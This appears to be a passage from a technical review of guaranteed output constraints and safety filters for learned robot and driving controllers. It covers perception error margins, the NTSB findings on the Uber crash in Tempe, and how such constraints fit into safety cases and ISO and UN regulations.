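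Other systems change how the model generates its actions. *Neuro-Symbolic Safety Guidance for Vision-Language-Action Models via Constrained Flow Matching* (2026) builds the barrier conditions into the generation process. *Specification-Aware Distribution Shaping for Robotics Foundation Models* (2026) makes the smallest change to a model's action probabilities that meets rules about order and timing, such as "reach the shelf within ten seconds and stay out of the marked area until then".

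Restricted decoding applies to robots that plan with a language model, which writes the plan one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. *Meta-Ctrl* (2026) gives zero probability to any token that would make a valid plan impossible, so the finished plan always satisfies the stated rules. This also seems to improve performance. On a benchmark of household tasks, a small open model with Meta-Ctrl beat every model on the leaderboard, including much larger ones from 2024. The guarantee covers only the written plan. A plan that says "put the knife on the table" doesn't limit how fast the arm moves past a person's hand.

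### Filter or trained-in layer

Researchers disagree about whether to add a limit after training or train the network with the limit in place. A filter added after training works with any existing model, and engineers can check or replace it separately. Hu and colleagues make this argument for AEGIS, and their average task success rose without retraining. Yang, Chen and colleagues (2022) warn in *Differentiable Safe Controller Design through Control Barrier Functions* that a filter corrects one command at a time and can have unpredictable long-term effects. In their numerical experiments, two types of layer trained as part of the network performed better than a separate filter.

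The drone experiment by Yun and colleagues gives the clearest comparison between training with their layer and adding it afterward. A network trained without the ceiling, with the layer added only for the test, was safe in all 1,000 episodes. The network trained with the layer was equally safe, and its errors were 41% to 45% lower. The comparison probably exaggerates the gap somewhat, because the network trained with the layer was the best of ten training runs and had started as a copy of the unconstrained one, so it had more training.

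When the network was trained with the layer and then flown without it, the drone broke through the ceiling in every episode, by half a metre on average. The network had evidently learned to rely on the layer's correction instead of avoiding the ceiling itself. A layer used during training must therefore never fail or be disabled in operation, whereas a network that has learned to avoid violations offers some protection if its filter fails.

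Training with the layer probably improves performance more when the limit often changes the command. It helped a great deal for the drone, whose task pushes it into the ceiling on every loop. In Brosowsky's car-following experiment, the interval was wide in ordinary traffic, and a separate clip did just as well as training with the layer. No study discussed here directly varies how often the limit changes the command. A filter is the sensible choice for a large robot model that rarely comes near its limits, but training with the layer is worth the extra computing time if a task regularly runs along a limit.

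### Safe but stuck

A barrier layer blocks dangerous commands but doesn't help the robot reach its goal. Suppose a robot is 1 m from the centre of a round obstacle with a radius of 0.5 m, its goal is directly behind the obstacle, and α = 1. The network commands 1 m/s straight ahead. The barrier condition allows at most 0.375 m/s in that direction, and the nearest permitted command is straight ahead at 0.375 m/s. Because the correction never adds sideways movement, the robot slows to a permanent stop in front of the obstacle.

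Xiao and colleagues reduce this risk in their driving system by covering each obstacle with one large disk centred to one side of it, so that the correction pushes the car around the other side. They warn that several small disks can create traps between them.

Robot models can get stuck in other ways. Hu and colleagues observed that after avoiding an obstacle, the arm was sometimes higher above the table than in almost all of its training data. The model then behaved erratically and didn't return to the task. They suggest adding such positions to the training data. When KNOWS cannot tell which object the robot is reaching for, it treats all of them as obstacles, including the one that the robot should pick up. If it finds no safe command, it triggers an emergency stop, which can itself be dangerous, for example when the arm is holding a pan of hot oil over somebody's hand.

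Escaping such situations requires a component that plans beyond the next command. *STeP* (Torshizi, Singh and colleagues, 2026) translates an instruction into formal rules about space and time, monitors them while the robot works, and uses any violation to replan. It finished 80% of 49 simulated test cases without breaking a rule. On a real tabletop, it raised the rate of safe success by up to 45 percentage points over a planner without such rules.

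## What happens to the guarantee when perception is wrong?

A constraint layer keeps a command inside the interval it receives, even if the software computed that interval from wrong measurements. The safety guarantee therefore depends on the measurements as well as the layer. In the car-following example, the ego vehicle can stop in time if the measured distance and speeds are correct and the car ahead brakes no harder than assumed, but the layer cannot enforce either condition.

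### A safe distance for the wrong speed

With both cars at 25 m/s, the minimum distance was 24.0 m. If the tracker estimates 25 m/s but the car ahead is travelling at 20 m/s, that car can stop within 25.0 m instead of 39.1 m, so the true minimum distance is 38.0 m. An ego vehicle 24 m behind keeps the calculated minimum distance but is 14 m too close. If the car ahead brakes at 8 m/s² and the ego vehicle responds as the formula assumes, they collide at a relative speed of about 12 m/s.

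The gradual limit from Brosowsky's thesis doesn't prevent this, because it uses the same wrong speed. At a gap of 40 m, the correct upper limit on acceleration would be −4.5 m/s², which is firm braking, but the wrong speed gives a limit of 0.2 m/s².

Such an error usually has no consequences. If the car ahead keeps a steady 20 m/s, the ego vehicle brakes once the gap falls to 24 m and matches that car's speed about 6 m later. A crash also requires the car ahead to brake hard, so a test drive can easily miss the fault.

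If engineers know how large the errors can be, they can restore the guarantee by calculating the limit for the worst case. Suppose the measured speed of the car ahead is wrong by at most 1 m/s and the distance by at most 2 m. The car ahead may then be travelling at 24 m/s and be 2 m closer than measured, so the measured gap must be at least

$$d_{min}(25,\,24) + 2 = 27.0 + 2 = 29.0 \text{ m}$$

A 1 m/s error in the ego vehicle's speed requires more extra distance, about 4.4 m, though cars usually measure their own speed well.

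The guarantee now depends on the error bounds being correct. If a bound comes from conformal prediction and covers 99% of measurements, a controller that issues ten commands a second will base an average of six commands a minute on measurements outside the bound. These failures probably come in clusters, because whatever causes a tracking error in one frame is often still there in the next.

### What a margin can absorb

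| What goes wrong | Effect on the limit | Does a margin help? |
|---|---|---|
| Measurement error within a known bound | Somewhat too loose | Yes |
| Missed object | No limit for that object | No |
| Wrong rule | Fits a future that doesn't happen | Only if the mistake is a number, such as an assumed braking rate |
| Empty permitted set | No command satisfies it | No, margins make this more frequent |
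| Conditions outside those assumed, such as ice or fog | The braking rate or error bound no longer holds | Only if engineers chose the margin for those conditions |

If perception misses the car ahead, the controller treats the road as open and permits acceleration at 3 m/s² regardless of the real gap, and no reasonable margin can compensate for this error.

Margins also make the car brake hard for more harmless cut-ins. With the error bounds above, the upper limit meets the lower limit of −3.5 m/s² at a measured gap of 32.8 m instead of 27.7 m, so the emergency mode starts about 5 m earlier.

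### Barrier conditions with a margin

*Guaranteeing Safety of Learned Perception Modules via Measurement-Robust Control Barrier Functions* (Dean, Taylor and colleagues, 2020) adds a margin for estimation error to the barrier condition. The robot that must stay at least 0.2 m from a wall had a speed limit of 2(*d* − 0.2). If the estimated distance can be wrong by up to 0.1 m, the limit becomes 2(*d* − 0.1 − 0.2). At an estimated 0.7 m, the robot may drive at 0.8 m/s instead of 1.0 m/s. It stops at an estimated 0.3 m, when the true distance is between 0.2 and 0.4 m.

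In general, a wrong estimate also affects the calculation of how the system moves and what a command does. The condition is therefore

$$L_f h(\hat x) + L_g h(\hat x)\,u + \alpha(h(\hat x)) \;\ge\; \epsilon\,(K_1 + K_2 \lVert u \rVert)$$

Here *x̂* is the estimated state and *ε* is the largest possible estimation error. *L_f h* is the rate at which the barrier function *h* changes without a command, *L_g h·u* is the command's contribution, and *α(h)* is the permitted rate of decrease. The constants *K₁* and *K₂* bound how quickly these terms vary with the state, so the left-hand side can be wrong by at most the right-hand side. The right-hand side grows with the size of the command, because a strong command based on a wrong position can do more harm. A standard solver can still find the nearest permitted command.

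The theory also shows how much error is tolerable. For a robot at position *p* that commands its velocity near a round obstacle with centre *c*, it is enough that

$$\epsilon < \frac{\lVert L_g h \rVert}{2K_2} = \frac{\lVert p - c \rVert}{2}$$

A robot 1 m from the centre can therefore tolerate a position error of just under 0.5 m. This result assumes no limit on the size of commands, however, and a robot with limited motors may have no permitted command even when the error is much smaller. For such cases, Dean and colleagues let the solver relax the safety constraint, so safety is no longer assured.

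Engineers can use the tolerable error to decide where to collect training images. The paper models the error as falling with the square root of the number of training images taken near the current state. Where the tolerable error is half as large, the network needs more than four times as many images. Dean and colleagues link this model to a high-probability bound for one class of regression methods, so it doesn't automatically apply to a deep network.

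The condition was tested on a simulated Segway, a two-wheeled vehicle that has to balance. A regression model trained on 800 camera images estimated its position and tilt. From the same starting point, the Segway left its safe set with an ordinary barrier condition and stayed inside with the robust one. The margin was set for errors of at most 0.2, but the largest error in the robust run was 0.201, so strictly speaking the theorem didn't apply to that run. The constants were also estimated by sampling, which can make them too small.

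The main obstacle in traffic is the further assumption that each measurement alone determines the state. A camera image of a parked van can look the same whether or not a child is standing behind it.

### Observers and error budgets

One image also doesn't show how fast an object is moving. An observer is an algorithm that combines measurements over time with a model of the motion to estimate the full state. The Kalman filter is the best-known example. Bae, Roh and Choi (2025), in *Learning Safety-Compatible Observers for Unknown Systems*, train an observer together with a bound on its error, so that a controller like the one above has a value for *ε*. The bound is

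$$\lVert x - \hat x\rVert \le \sqrt{\frac{V_0}{c}}\,e^{-\lambda t/2} + \sqrt{\frac{\rho_u}{\lambda c}}\,e_u + \sqrt{\frac{\rho_y}{\lambda c}}\,e_y + \sqrt{\frac{\Delta}{\lambda c}}$$

The term with *V₀* is the error in the initial estimate, which fades at a rate set by *λ*. The next two terms contain the largest errors in the recorded commands (*e_u*) and in the measurements (*e_y*), and *Δ* accounts for the errors of the learned models. The designers choose *c*, *λ*, *ρ_u* and *ρ_y*.

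In one simulation, the observer received only a bicycle's sideways distance from a curved path and had to infer its heading error. With the chosen values, the bound multiplies errors in commands and measurements by 5. If neither error exceeded 0.05, the bound would be 0.5 plus the part for model error. The typical error in the test, with noise in both signals, was 0.059 after the first second. A controller that relies on the bound would need a margin more than eight times the typical error, on a path where the sideways distance ranged only from −0.8 to 0.8. The test also used Gaussian noise, which has no maximum, so strictly the bound gives no finite limit for this test.

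The model term is harder still. *Δ* is under a square root, so it must fall by a factor of 100 to make that term ten times smaller. *Δ* also depends on the largest model error anywhere in the operating range, which a finite set of samples cannot establish for an unknown system. Bae and colleagues use HardNet's correction formula to make a pair of auxiliary networks satisfy the condition for shrinking errors. But the observer uses a separate network trained to imitate that pair, and any difference between them adds to *Δ*. The simulations used direct measurements instead of camera images, and no safe controller acted on the estimates.

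Wang and colleagues extend the bound to the vehicle's motion. They take the range of estimates that slight changes to an image can cause, use it to calculate every state the vehicle could reach over a set time, and check that all of those states are safe.

Engineers can also do the calculation in reverse, first finding the largest error the controller can tolerate and then deriving a requirement for perception. In the car-following example, 5 m of extra distance covers a distance error of 2 m and a speed error of 1 m/s together. If the distance measurement were exact, the same 5 m would cover a speed error of about 1.7 m/s. The perception team can choose whichever combination is easier to achieve.

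### The crash in Tempe

None of these margins would have saved the pedestrian in Tempe, because the driving system failed to predict where she would go. According to the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the sensors reported no faults, and the lidar located her more than five seconds before the impact.

| Time before impact | Label | Predicted movement |
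|---|---|---|
| 5.6 s | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 s | Unknown object | Stays in place |
| 4.2 s | Vehicle | Stays in place |
| 3.9 s | Vehicle | Along the neighbouring lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 s | Alternates between vehicle and unknown | Alternates between staying in place and following the lane |
| 2.6 s | Bicycle | Stays in place |
| 2.5 s | Bicycle | Along the neighbouring lane |
| 1.5 s | Unknown object | Stays in place, partly in the car's lane |
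| 1.2 s | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

The software predicted each object's path from its earlier positions and from a typical goal for its label, such as following the lane. It discarded the earlier positions whenever the label changed. Unknown objects had no goal, so the software predicted that they would stay where they were. For a person walking across a 3.5 m lane at 1.4 m/s, that prediction is wrong by the full width of the lane after 2.5 s.

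The NTSB gives two descriptions of how the software treated pedestrians away from crosswalks. In one passage, it says the system never classified her as a pedestrian because there was no crosswalk. In another, it says the software did not assign such pedestrians a goal of crossing, but could still predict a crossing from their measured speed if it kept classifying them as pedestrians. The second description suggests that the software could label people away from crosswalks as pedestrians, contrary to the IEEE Spectrum account. Under either description, the design did not properly account for people crossing outside crosswalks, although Uber trained its operators to expect them.

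The software detected the emergency 1.2 seconds before the impact. Its output had two hard limits, a maximum deceleration of 7 m/s² and a maximum jerk of 5 m/s³. No command within those limits could prevent the collision, so the permitted set was empty, and the fallback was a bad one. The software suppressed braking for one second so that it could verify the hazard or the operator could take over. It then sounded an alert and planned a gradual slowdown, because the design did not allow maximum braking just to soften an impact. The car hit the pedestrian at 39 mph (17.4 m/s). The NTSB named the operator's distraction as the probable cause, but the design relied on the operator to intervene and gave her no warning when the suppression began.

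The jerk limit would have done harm even without the suppression. The recorded speeds imply that the car was about 22 m from her when the software recognised the emergency. With the limit at 5 m/s³, the car would have taken 1.4 s to reach full permitted braking and would have hit her at about 15 m/s. Uber later raised the limit to 20 m/s³, which would have reduced the impact speed to about 10 m/s.

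A limit on labels or positions would not have helped, because every label the system gave her was valid and every position it estimated was plausible. A stopping limit could have helped if it had covered everywhere she might go. With a response time of half a second and braking at 7 m/s², the car needed about 38 m to stop, so it had to start responding about two seconds before the impact. In that time, a person moving at 2 m/s covers 4 m, enough to reach the next lane. But a car with this rule would also brake for many cyclists who stay in their lane. Keeping her earlier positions would have been a much less disruptive fix, because they showed that she was crossing.

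Uber made that change after the crash, added crossing away from crosswalks as a possible goal, and then ran the recorded sensor data through the new software. According to the NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, Uber said the new version classified her correctly 4.5 seconds before the original time of impact and would have started braking more than 4 seconds before it. Uber ran this test itself, on the one case its engineers knew they had to fix, so the result doesn't show how the software would handle other pedestrians.

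### A simpler check with its own brakes

Volvo had equipped the car with an independent safeguard, automatic emergency braking, but Uber switched it off whenever the self-driving system was active. Uber did this because the two systems' radars used the same frequencies and the brake module could not prioritize one system's braking command over the other's.

Volvo later simulated its system with 20 variations of the pedestrian's movement. In 17, the car avoided the collision by slowing enough for her to walk out of its path. In the other three, it hit her at less than 10 mph. Braking started 1.4 seconds before the original time of impact, only 0.2 seconds before Uber's software recognised the emergency, so most of the difference in outcome came from braking at once. The simulation assumed ideal sensors. The NTSB also cites a track test by Thatcham Research, a British vehicle-safety organisation,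 in which the same car model avoided a dummy pushing a bicycle or slowed considerably before hitting it.

An even simpler check uses lidar geometry alone. It removes the points that lie on the road surface, groups the rest into objects, and tests whether any object is in the strip of road the car is about to cover. If the car could not stop before that object, the check lowers the upper limit on acceleration. The final limit is the lower of two values:

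$$a \le \min(a_{main},\; a_{check})$$

The check can therefore require more braking than the main system does, but it can never allow more acceleration. It needs no labels, so a change of label cannot affect it.

In Tempe, this check would have reacted when the pedestrian entered the car's lane, about 1.5 seconds and 28 m before the impact. If the brakes had taken 0.3 s to respond and then immediately slowed the car at 7 m/s², it would have hit her at about 9 m/s, half the actual impact speed. Avoiding her would have required stronger braking or a prediction that she was about to enter the lane.

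Simple checks have assumptions too. If the software treats the road as flat and the road rises by 2%, the surface 50 m ahead is 1 m higher than expected and looks like a wall. Ignoring everything below a certain height avoids this false alarm, but the software may then miss a person lying on the road. Spray and exhaust can also reflect enough laser light to look solid.

Treating every object as stationary doesn't work in traffic. At 25 m/s, the car would need a gap of 63.0 m to the car ahead, more than the 50 m it normally keeps, so it would brake constantly. The check therefore has to measure the speed of objects by tracking them from one scan to the next. Tracking doesn't require labels, but it makes the check slightly less simple.

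Uber suppressed emergency braking because of false alarms. After removing the suppression and keeping Volvo's system active, Uber told the NTSB that false alarms had not increased. But it was testing on a one-mile loop at no more than 25 mph, where a car braking at 7 m/s² stops in about 9 m and has to react only to nearby objects. The result is therefore weak evidence about false alarms at 45 mph. Unnecessary braking also creates a risk of rear-end collisions. Before the Tempe crash, Uber's test cars had 37 crashes and incidents in self-driving mode, and in 25 of them another vehicle hit the test car from behind. The NTSB doesn't report how many of these followed unnecessary braking.

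### When the network and its limit fail together

In the car-following controller, the tracker supplies both the network's input and the values used to compute the limit on its output. If the tracker reports 25 m/s for a car travelling at 20 m/s, the network responds as if the car were going 25 m/s, and the limit allows that response. A limit computed this way can correct a bad output from the network but not a bad measurement from the tracker. The camera-based driving system of Xiao and colleagues had the same weakness, and they attribute most of the crashes that happened with the barrier layer in use to wrong estimates.

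Extra sensors don't solve this if they feed the same software. Uber's car had lidar, radar and cameras, but a single process combined their data and discarded the pedestrian's tracking history whenever it reclassified her. A backup needs its own path from sensor to brakes and a rule for which command takes priority.

Even separate systems can fail for the same reason, such as fog that affects both camera and lidar. Suppose each of two detectors misses one obstacle in 1,000. If the misses were independent, both would miss the same obstacle once in a million. If a tenth of the misses have a shared cause that blinds both detectors, both miss the same obstacle about once in 10,000, a hundred times as often. Multiplying the two separate miss rates can therefore greatly overstate how good the backup is, so engineers have to run both detectors on the same recordings and count the obstacles that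 both miss.

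## What can a safety case claim from a guaranteed output constraint?

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. It starts from a claim, such as "the car stops at stop signs", and explains why several smaller claims together establish it. The smallest claims rest directly on evidence, such as a proof, a test report or measurements. This structure lets an assessor reject a single step and say what is missing.

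### An example with stop signs

*Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for machine learning (ML) components* (Hawkins, 2025) builds part of a safety case for a network that finds road signs in camera images. Hawkins starts with a permitted number of missed stop signs per 1,000 miles and derives the requirement that the network detect a stop sign in 95% of the frames where one is within 80 m. Two further requirements limit false detections and allow a position error of at most 1.2 m. Hawkins then combines all three into one requirement, a mean average precision of at least 0.90, which the network must also meet in rain, fog and glare.

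The evidence includes about 52,000 images from German roads, excluding signs that don't exist in Britain. People who had no part in developing the network assembled a separate test set of images. In a robustness test, the score stayed at or above 0.90 for artificial haze settings up to 0.5.

Each step needs its own justification. Suppose branches completely hide one stop sign in twenty, and the network detects the other nineteen in every frame. If every sign is within 80 m for the same length of time, the network meets the 95% requirement, yet the car misses 5% of all stop signs. The network is also supposed to spot stop signs in fog at least as well as a competent human driver, so somebody has to show how much real fog a setting of 0.5 in the haze test represents.

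### One claim and its premises

A guaranteed output constraint proves only one step of a safety case's argument. For example, a safety case might claim that a learned car-following controller does not cause a rear-end collision on a motorway. The word "cause" excludes collisions with cars that cut in too closely, so the safety case needs a separate claim for those. The table lists what must be true for the car-following claim to hold and what evidence could show it.

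| Premise | Evidence |
|---|---|
| The command always stays within the interval | The construction of the constraint layer proves it |
| A command within the interval prevents the collision, under stated assumptions | A mathematical proof that somebody else has checked |
| The assumptions hold in the intended conditions | Brake tests on wet roads and worn tyres; recordings of how hard other cars brake |
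| The measured distance and speeds are accurate enough | Errors against a reference sensor, counted separately for rain, darkness and fog, and including missed vehicles |
| A permitted command always exists | A proof over the whole range of inputs, or a tested fallback |
| Code and hardware implement the layer correctly | Code review, tests and an analysis of hardware faults |
| Engine and brakes carry out the command | Measured response times and monitoring for faults |

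The constraint layer's proof covers only the first premise. The second premise has a separate mathematical proof about vehicle motion, which needs an independent check because the original derivation of the RSS distance contained an error.

Brosowsky's emergency mode ensures that a command always exists, but it may request braking at 7 m/s², twice what the standard for adaptive cruise control allows at motorway speed. The safety case has to justify this exception, including the risk to a car close behind.

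The code is more complicated than the idea of an interval suggests, because Brosowsky calculates the upper limit with one formula if the car reaches full braking before it stops and another if it stops sooner. Above 2.58 m/s, the first formula always applies. Below that speed, the choice of formula depends on the upper limit being calculated, so tests should concentrate on these low speeds.

Software can also break the first premise in a way the mathematics doesn't cover. Computers represent the result of an undefined calculation, such as infinity minus infinity, by a special value called NaN ("not a number"). Every test of whether NaN is larger or smaller than something comes out false, so NaN passes unchanged through a clip written as "if the command is above the upper limit, use the upper limit" and the same for the lower limit. The sigmoid of NaN is also NaN. Corrupted weights can produce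 this value, so a guarantee for all weights needs one more line of code to catch it.

If *r* is the rate of collisions that the controller causes, the premises give an upper bound:

$$r \le r_{proof} + r_{assumptions} + r_{inputs} + r_{empty} + r_{code} + r_{actuators}$$

Each term is the rate of collisions caused by the failure of one premise. An unconstrained network would add another term for its own bad commands. Suppose bad commands would cause 50 collisions in 100 million hours and wrong inputs would cause 10. The constraint prevents the first 50, but to reduce the other 10, engineers have to improve the sensors or enlarge the margins.

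### What survives retraining

Brosowsky explains that engineers usually cannot compare a retrained network with its predecessor in detail, so earlier tests are generally no longer valid and must be repeated. The proof for a constraint layer doesn't depend on the network's weights, so engineers can retrain the controller and keep their evidence about the output interval, the code that enforces it, and the brakes.

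Developers who retrain the tracker have to measure its errors again. Retraining the controller can also make the same tracker errors more dangerous. In the earlier example, a wrong speed estimate gave a minimum distance of 24 m when the car needed 38 m. A controller that keeps a gap of 50 m and one that has learned to follow at 30 m both stay within their intervals, but only the first has enough room.

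A retrained controller could also brake at 3.5 m/s² for no reason. The interval permits this on an open road, and the car behind might not stop in time. The claim about rear-ending the car ahead doesn't cover this hazard, so the team still has to test how the new network drives.

The constraint is most valuable in situations that nobody anticipated. ISO 21448 classifies driving scenarios as known or unknown, and as hazardous or harmless. Testing can move a scenario from unknown to known only after somebody has found it, but a constraint layer works without that step. If an odd reflection confuses the controller but the distance and speed measurements are correct, the interval still prevents the collision, so the scenario is harmless even though it remains unknown.

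### Integrity levels

Under ISO 26262, the standard for faults in vehicle electronics and software, engineers rate each hazard by how severe the harm could be, how often the car is in a situation where it could happen, and how well people could still avert it. These ratings determine whether the hazard needs only ordinary quality management or is assigned one of four Automotive Safety Integrity Levels, from A to D. Level D has the strictest requirements, including a target of fewer than one dangerous random hardware failure per 100 million hours.

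The standard calls for engineers to trace every safety requirement to the part of the software that fulfils it. This is hard with a large neural network because no particular weight fulfils a requirement such as "keep a safe distance". A constraint layer with a few dozen lines of code is much easier to trace, review and test.

ISO 26262 lets engineers divide a safety integrity level between redundant components, each of which must meet the safety requirement alone. They can split level D into C and A, into B and B, or into D and ordinary quality management. With the last split, the constraint layer must meet level D and the network needs only ordinary quality management.

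The split is valid only if the components are sufficiently independent. The main objection is that a constraint layer at the end of a network usually runs in the same program and on the same chip as the network, so a memory fault could corrupt both at once. The split also makes the layer safety-critical, so any error in it matters as much as an error in the brakes.

Engineers can enforce the limit twice. They can keep the built-in layer, because it helps training, and repeat the check on a separate processor with its own memory and power supply. For a single acceleration command, the second check needs two comparisons and a test for NaN. Brosowsky describes a similar arrangement, in which a supervisor calculates the safe set and a safe guard enforces it, and both are independent of prediction and planning. Because the built-in layer keeps the command within the interval, any correction by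 the second check beyond a small rounding tolerance indicates a fault.

This also works for more complicated limits. Finding the nearest permitted command for a robot arm may require an optimisation solver, but checking a command only requires substituting it into each inequality. The small component can therefore check the command and trigger a fallback if any inequality fails, while the solver stays on the large processor. The fallback must also meet the higher level.

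I find this reply convincing for the layer but not for the data it uses.

The limit depends on the measured gap and speeds, so the level D requirement also applies to the components that supply those measurements. If a neural tracker supplies them, the strictest requirement has moved from one neural network to another. An independent radar or lidar check, described in the previous section, can take over part of that requirement.

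### What the standards and regulations require

None of the documents below requires a constraint layer in a neural network. Some name related measures, such as range checks or speed limits. The others leave the design open, so an output limit can serve as part of the evidence.

| Document | Status in October 2026 | Subject | Output limits and monitors |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO 26262 | Second edition, 2018 | Faults in electronics and software | Names range checks and monitoring |
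| ISO 21448 | Published in 2022 | Insufficient performance without a fault | Compatible |
| ISO/PAS 8800 | Published in December 2024 | AI in road vehicles | Compatible, as an architectural measure |
| UL 4600 | Third edition, 2023 | Safety cases for autonomous products | Compatible |
| ISO 10218 | Revised in 2025 | Industrial robots | Names limits on speed, distance and force |
| UN Regulation No. 157 | In force since 2021 | Automated lane keeping | Gives a formula for cut-ins |
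| UN global technical regulation on automated driving | Adopted in June 2026 | Whole driving systems | Compatible |
| Draft UN Regulation No. 185 | Not yet in force | Whole driving systems | Compatible |
| EU Regulation 2022/1426 | In force, amended in 2026 | Fully automated vehicles | Compatible |

ISO 26262 covers the premises that a fault can break, such as when a damaged chip sends a command outside the interval, while ISO 21448 covers those that can fail without a fault, such as when a tracker misjudges the speed of a lorry in spray. ISO 21448 also gives guidance on designing a safe driving policy, and Brosowsky presents RSS as one way to follow it.

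ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), known as ISO/PAS 8800, adds requirements for AI components. A draft of its scope included "architectural measures for the control and mitigation of failures", which could describe a constraint layer or a run-time monitor. The published scope does not focus on the details of specific methods such as deep neural networks. According to Hawkins, ISO/PAS 8800 requires an argument that the chosen measures are effective, and it leaves hardware faults and conventional software errors to ISO 26262.

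UL 4600, a standard from the US safety organisation UL, is built around the safety case. It lists the topics the argument must cover but doesn't set a required level of performance. A manufacturer can include a constraint layer as evidence and must then defend the premises of its guarantee like any others.

The robot standards specify output limits most directly. ISO 10218 covers robots that slow down or stop as a person approaches, and robots whose force stays low enough for contact. When a person approaches, the minimum distance between them is the sum of the distances the person and the robot move while the robot reacts and stops, plus allowances for errors in both measured positions. The reasoning is the same as in car following, except that it includes measurement error from the start.

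Among the rules for cars, UN Regulation No. 157 comes closest. It covers systems that keep a car in its lane on a motorway without constant supervision. If a slower vehicle cuts in and holds its speed, the car must avoid a collision whenever the time to collision exceeds

$$\frac{v_{rel}}{2 \cdot 6} + 0.35 \text{ s}$$

where *v_rel* is the difference in speed in metres per second and 6 m/s² is the assumed braking rate. The rule applies only if the sideways movement was visible for at least 0.72 s beforehand. At a difference of 10 m/s, the formula gives 1.18 s, or a gap of 11.8 m. A car that starts to respond at that moment, takes half a second and then brakes at 7 m/s² needs 12.1 m. Brosowsky's proof uses those two values, so it would not be enough to show compliance with this regulation. A safety case has to compare its assumptions with the applicable rule, even when the proof itself is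 correct.

The newer UN rules take a broader approach. The vote on them took place on 24 June 2026, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) reports that a driving system must at least match a competent human driver, and that manufacturers must have an audited safety management system and keep monitoring their vehicles after sale. *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), by the law firm Sidley, notes that the rules emphasise the safety case instead of a single performance figure. A session report on GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle regulations, likewise describes less reliance on pass/fail tests.

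The rules have two legal routes. According to AUTOCRYPT's *The UN GTR for ADS*, countries write the global technical regulation into their own law, while Regulation No. 185 lets participating countries recognise each other's approvals. No. 185 cannot take effect before the end of January 2027. The United Nations (2026) sent the draft to the participating countries on 30 July 2026, and it becomes law unless more than a fifth of them object within six months. UN News expected the rules to enter into force about a month after the vote, which is too early for No. 185.

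It is still unclear how much weight assessors will give to a mathematical proof. GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document on Global Technical Regulation* (2026) describes draft guidance on evidence, and a refined version is planned for a meeting in September 2026.

The EU has allowed driverless vehicles for specific uses since 2022, but only up to 1,500 registrations per vehicle type each year. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) begins to lift this cap with automated valet parking, in which a car parks itself at very low speed. The assumptions behind a stopping limit are much easier to defend at that speed. At 10 km/h, a car that responds in half a second and brakes at 5 m/s² stops within about 2.2 m, so its sensors need to be reliable only at short range.

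In the United States, manufacturers certify their own vehicles without prior government approval, and the global technical regulation can work with such a system. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), the US representative announced in January 2026 that the country would publish the draft regulation for public comment. A US manufacturer can already use a safety case to organise its evidence, whether or not the regulation becomes US law.

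### Arguments from miles and simulation

The most familiar alternative to a proof is to drive a long way without an accident. Brosowsky gives a statistical test for this. If *s* is the average distance between accidents that society accepts and *γ* is the desired confidence, the car must drive

$$s_0 \ge -\ln(1-\gamma)\, s$$

without an accident. At 95% confidence, that is three times the accepted distance. If human drivers have one fatal crash per 100 million miles, close to the US rate, the test takes 300 million miles without a fatal crash. If the plan allows for one fatal crash, it takes 474 million miles. To show that the car is twice as safe as a human driver, it must cover 600 million miles without one.

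A hundred cars driving at 25 mph day and night would take almost 14 years to cover 300 million miles, and a fleet of 3,000 would take about five and a half months. But if the developer retrains the network every month, no single version covers that distance, so the developer has to argue that the miles driven with older versions still count.

Splitting the claim into premises makes the statistics easier. Suppose a large error in the measured speed leads to a fatal crash one time in 10,000, because the car ahead rarely brakes hard at the same moment. Developers then only need to show that such errors happen at most once in 10,000 miles, which takes 30,000 miles without one. The one-in-10,000 chance of a fatal crash also needs evidence, which recordings of ordinary traffic can help provide.

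Mobileye's Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues proposed another shortcut for perception, which Brosowsky summarises. Three sensor systems vote, so the result is wrong only if at least two of them fail together. If each fails at a rate *e*, and joint failures are at most *c* times as frequent as they would be with full independence, the combined rate is at most

$$3\,c\,e^2$$

With *e* = 10⁻⁵ and *c* = 3, the result is about 10⁻⁹. If these are rates per hour, testing each system separately takes 300,000 failure-free hours, while testing the combination directly would take three billion.

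The saving in test time depends on *c*, which is hard to measure. Joint failures of two systems would happen about three times in ten billion hours, so testing that rate directly would take longer than the test it was supposed to replace. With *c* at 100, as in the earlier example of two detectors with a shared cause, the same formula gives 3 × 10⁻⁸ per hour, about thirty times the target. Engineers can look for shared causes faster by testing in fog, spray and low sun, but they can't be sure they have found them all.

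Simulation can cover more situations than road tests, including ones too dangerous to stage. Brosowsky warns that it cannot replace road tests, because every simulator simplifies the vehicle, its sensors and its surroundings. For a constrained controller, simulation is most useful when engineers deliberately violate the proof's assumptions, for example by making the brakes respond in 0.8 s instead of the assumed 0.5 s, and record when the first collision happens.

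Unlike any argument from premises, road testing can reveal a hazard that nobody thought to include in the safety case, such as other drivers running into the test car because it brakes too often.

### What developers publish

NVIDIA's *Autonomous Vehicles Safety Report* shows how a supplier presents such measures to the public. NVIDIA sells car makers chips and driving software, including networks that turn sensor data directly into trajectories. It recommends combining generative AI with uncertainty estimates and "guardrails". Its safety system, Halos, announced in March 2025, includes redundant hardware and an "advanced algorithmic safety layer".

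An assessor can't tell from that label what the layer guarantees. To use the layer in a safety case, a car maker would need to know the set of permitted commands, the assumed braking rates and response times, the tolerated sensor errors, and what happens when no command is permitted.

NVIDIA also runs an inspection laboratory that checks its partners' products against standards including ISO 26262, ISO 21448 and ISO/PAS 8800. Accreditation by a US body supports the claim that the laboratory is competent to inspect, but it doesn't assess any particular car. The laboratory inspects products that run on NVIDIA's own platform, so a regulator may reasonably want a second assessment from someone with no commercial interest in the result.

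Outsiders can check Mobileye's claim more easily because the company published the RSS formulas and their assumptions. Braun's correction came from such a check.
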